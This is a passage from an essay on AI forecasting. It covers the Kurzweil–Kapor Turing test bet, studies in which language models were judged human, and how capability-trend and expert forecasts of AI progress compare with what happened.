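Even a computer that nobody could tell from a person would fail the second condition in some trials, because it would be as likely as anyone else to come third or fourth. A session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

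Either side can call a session before 2029 by paying for it. Nobody had reported one by late 2026, and the bet was still open. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass in time, in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. He tried it and was unimpressed, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

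The strongest claim since then is in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, then had to say which was the person. The study ran 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates in one experiment and 158 paid online participants in another, who served as either judges or human contestants. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

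| | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each contestant | Five minutes, shared between two |
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Human competitors | Three, chosen by a committee | One other participant |
| Standard | Two conditions, as above | Seeming human at least as often as a real person |

A judge in the bet has nearly 50 times as long with each contestant as a judge in Jones and Bergen's study had. More time helps, but perhaps not by much. In a later experiment with 205 new participants, GPT-5 still won 59% of 15-minute games (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). Most judges in Jones and Bergen's study made small talk, asking about people's day or their opinions. A committee trying to prevent cheating would presumably choose judges who know where language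 models go wrong, and Jones and Bergen suggest testing with experts and longer conversations.

The instructions mattered more than the time. GPT-4.5 won 73% when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, but 36% without a character. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models succeeded by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

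This weakens the bet as a test of the forecast. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that passing would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans" (quoted by AI Impacts). But a program could pass by imitating a chatty person while being unable to do most people's jobs, and a system that outperformed people at all intellectual work could fail by answering too well. AI systems are also better at some kinds of imitation than others. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 short tests on six tasks, from conversation to predicting where people look in a picture. They found that the gap between humans and AI was narrowing but had not closed. If Kurzweil wins the bet, it will therefore settle less about human-level AI than he and Kapor expected in 2002.

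### Recent forecasts from capability trends

Forecasts based on measured capability can be checked sooner than Kurzweil's, and many of the recent ones have underestimated the pace of progress. Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate slightly in case the faster recent growth continued.

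Cotra abandoned the forecast within weeks, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, half of what she had predicted, with ten months of the year remaining. The model had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. She now guessed that the true time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's tasks are too short to check either forecast exactly. But if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from February, they would reach about 80 hours by December, twice the top of her original range.

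The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, erred in the other direction. It described AI systems taking over coding and then improving themselves to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its quantitative predictions with what happened and estimated the pace of each measure relative to the scenario. If a measure took 15 months to make the progress the scenario predicted for ten, its pace was 67%. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised it to about 75% with data up to July.

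The scenario's events run to December 2027, 32 months after it appeared. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would take 49 months and finish in May 2029. At 75%, they would take 43 months and finish in late 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted. In February they expected growth in computing and staff to slow, and they moved the period of self-improvement to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

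Individual results also varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at about $20 billion a year. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was on schedule compared with the forecasters' model, but at two-thirds of the predicted pace compared with their published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters graded their own predictions, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

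In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares how several groups of forecasters did over the previous 18 months. Todd finds that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and according to Todd, things they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

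| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

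Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

These misses amount to fewer separate failures than they appear to. Todd says a major reason for his own was that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on nearly every test. At least one forecast was too high. In a survey covering 2025, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best system scored 81%.

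Forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests were more accurate. Most of them correctly predicted that AI would have had little effect on GDP and employment by now. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check on a set of predictions with specific dates, also found mixed results. AI had probably met a prediction about making simple games, but it clearly couldn't yet turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure with ten hours of first-rate play. Fast progress on tests of mathematics and code therefore doesn't show that forecasts of human-level AI in general are too late by a similar amount.

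### What forecasters expected in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

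The condition makes the dates earlier. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI reaches this standard by 2100 and gives 2050 as the median date if it does. Their overall probability that AI reaches it by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so their overall median is some years later.

Both dates are about two decades after Kurzweil's. The standard used explains only part of the gap. "Every occupation" includes the hardest one, so a system that could do nine-tenths of office work at expert level would not count. But Kurzweil's standard is at least as strict, since he requires a machine to match the best person in each field.

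Superforecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress, which would be a reasonable basis for adjusting a forecast of a test score due next year. It is less clear that the panel's dates in the 2040s should be moved earlier for the same reason, because they depend mostly on how long the hardest remaining abilities take, and no one has a track record of forecasting that. The superforecasters here also gave slightly earlier dates than the experts, the reverse of the order Todd found on short-term questions.

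### Which forecasts people remember

Records of AI forecasts vary partly because of who compiles them and why. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists forecasts by two founders of the field, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Minsky in 1970 expected machines with average human intelligence in three to eight years. But because the site collects only failures, it can't show how often forecasters fail. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studies five cases in depth, including Kurzweil's, but they were all famous and so are unlikely to be typical.

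AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven predictions that it calls the loudest. Five had come due by September, and the only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four incorrect ones included forecasts that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

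This seems to contradict Todd's favourable view of company leaders, but the difference is largely in the scoring. The Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error in timing. Kurzweil is similarly lenient in his "essentially correct" category. Such lenience is fair for judging whether a forecaster understands the direction of a technology, but much less fair when the date is the whole point of the forecast, as it is with 2029.

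A better record would include little-known forecasters. *2025 in AI predictions* begins one by collecting dated predictions from many people and judging each. Without such records, luck is hard to rule out. If 100 people had each named a different year from 2001 to 2100 for human-level AI, five of them would be within two years of the truth, whatever their methods, and those five would be the ones asked to explain their success.

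For the method Kurzweil and Moravec share, the record is shorter still. Moravec's 2010 date is the clearest case of a forecast of human-level AI from brain estimates and hardware growth that has come due, and it failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a success rate from very few trials, gives

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2) = (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1/3

as the chance that the next one succeeds, which mostly reflects how little one trial reveals. Several more come due around 2030, including Kurzweil's date, the end of Vinge's range and Moravec's revised forecast. They all rely on much the same hardware trend, so they will probably succeed or fail together and add only about one more trial.
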